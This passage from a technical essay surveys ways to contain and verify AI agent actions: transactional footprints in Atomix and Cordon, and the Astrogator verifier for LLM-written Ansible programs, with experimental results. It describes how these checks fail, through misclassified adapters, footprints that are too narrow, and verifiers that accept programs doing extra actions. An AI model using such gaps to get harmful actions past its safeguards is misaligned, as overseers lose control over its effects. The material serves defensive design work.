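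In Atomix, a small adapter for each tool declares what a call reads and what it may change. These declarations make up the transaction's footprint. After the last step, Atomix rejects any additions to the footprint. It then waits for earlier work on the same resources to finish, and aborts the transaction if something the agent read has since changed.

One experiment used 500 emails that should not be sent, for instance because a later step had failed, and a matching set of 500 that should. Atomix sent all 500 valid emails and none of the invalid ones. A system that only tried to undo actions afterwards sent 400 of the 500 invalid emails.

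These results depend on the adapters. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately put the email in the wrong class, Atomix sent 300 of the 500. In another test, footprints that were too narrow let through 66 violations in 200 trials. A footprint that is too wide only makes other agents wait.

A transaction would catch the pricing fault only if agent B has read prices.py and agent A's change takes effect first. B's transaction then aborts, and B can try again with the new code. If B finishes first, nothing that A read has changed, so A's transaction goes through and breaks the invoice. Atomix can run a user-supplied check before it commits, and that check could include the project's tests.

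*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) also holds back irreversible effects, but it records where each result came from and validates the whole sequence before releasing any effects. In *Agentic Transaction* (2026), a transaction by definition commits only if it satisfies the task's requirements and preserves every "semantic invariant". Someone still has to write those invariants, which is the same problem as writing a contract.

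### A query that the user can confirm

When an agent writes a whole program, a verifier can still check it before it runs. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a verifier for Ansible. Ansible is a language for configuring servers, with steps such as "install this package" or "create this user".

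The user first confirms a formal query that reads almost like English, such as:

> move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"

The word "remote" matters because Ansible can also copy files from the computer that controls the servers. Astrogator represents a server as a collection of files, users and packages, each of which exists or doesn't and may have properties such as an owner. It identifies files by path, so it doesn't represent hard links correctly. It gets details such as the name of the numpy package on Debian from a knowledge base that Councilman and colleagues compiled by hand.

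Astrogator then runs the query and the program on a symbolic server, with unknowns in place of facts it hasn't established, and compares the changes they make. It accepts the program if the program makes all the changes the query makes.

Councilman and colleagues asked six models, five small open ones and GPT-4, to write ten programs for each of 21 tasks. They judged correctness mainly by running the programs on virtual machines.

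| Programs | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 334 correct | 277 | 57 |
| 926 incorrect | 70 | 856 |

About 80% of the programs Astrogator accepted were correct. One task accounts for 49 of the 70 wrong ones. The task was to copy a file that was already on the server, and no model produced a correct program for it. Astrogator accepted programs that copied a file from the controlling computer instead, because the result would be right if the two files had the same contents. Astrogator reports such assumptions for the user to review, but the experiment skipped the review. Without that task, about 93% of the accepted programs were correct.

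Seven other wrong programs did more than the query asked. Four overwrote a file that they should have created only if it was missing, and three restarted the server whether or not it needed it. Astrogator allows extra actions, whereas a separation-logic contract forbids a program from touching anything its precondition doesn't cover. When the file already exists, the contract would be {file ↦ c} C {file ↦ c}, and a program that replaced the contents would violate it. But separation logic would also reject a program that sensibly installs git before using it, unless the contract mentioned git.

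Most of the 57 false alarms occurred because the knowledge base listed only one of several valid answers. For instance, it listed `LC_ALL=C`, so Astrogator rejected `LC_ALL="C"`. Astrogator also rejected all 130 programs that contained shell commands, because it has no description of what those commands do. That would rule out much of what a coding agent does. The researchers wrote the queries themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether users would notice a wrong one.

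### Which actions fit

Ownership suits an action if a contract can name everything the action changes and one agent can have exclusive access to those things until the action is finished.

| Action | Can a contract name what changes? | Can one agent have exclusive use? |
|---|---|---|
| Edit a file in a private copy of a repository | Yes | Yes |
| Delete ten database rows by key | Yes, if the database's automatic rules are known | Yes, with a lock |
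| Move a meeting in a shared calendar | Yes, apart from any notifications | Only if the calendar can lock the entry |
| Run an installation script from the internet | Not without analysing the script | Only in a sandbox |
| Send an email | Only the mailbox, not what readers do next | Yes, but exclusive use doesn't prevent the harm |

Engineers can move some actions into the first group. A sandbox gives a script its own disk, so its unknown effects can't reach other files, although it may still send data over the network. A web service could let an agent reserve a resource before changing it. The provider would also have to document the side effects of each request, because outsiders can't derive them from the interface.

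Other actions can't be repaired this way, because the harm depends on what the data means. Deleting the wrong ten rows changes the same kind of state as deleting the right ten, and the proof is still valid if the contract lists the wrong keys.

Even a private copy is exclusive only until the agent merges it. By then, other people may have changed the functions the new code calls, so the combined version needs its own proof or tests.
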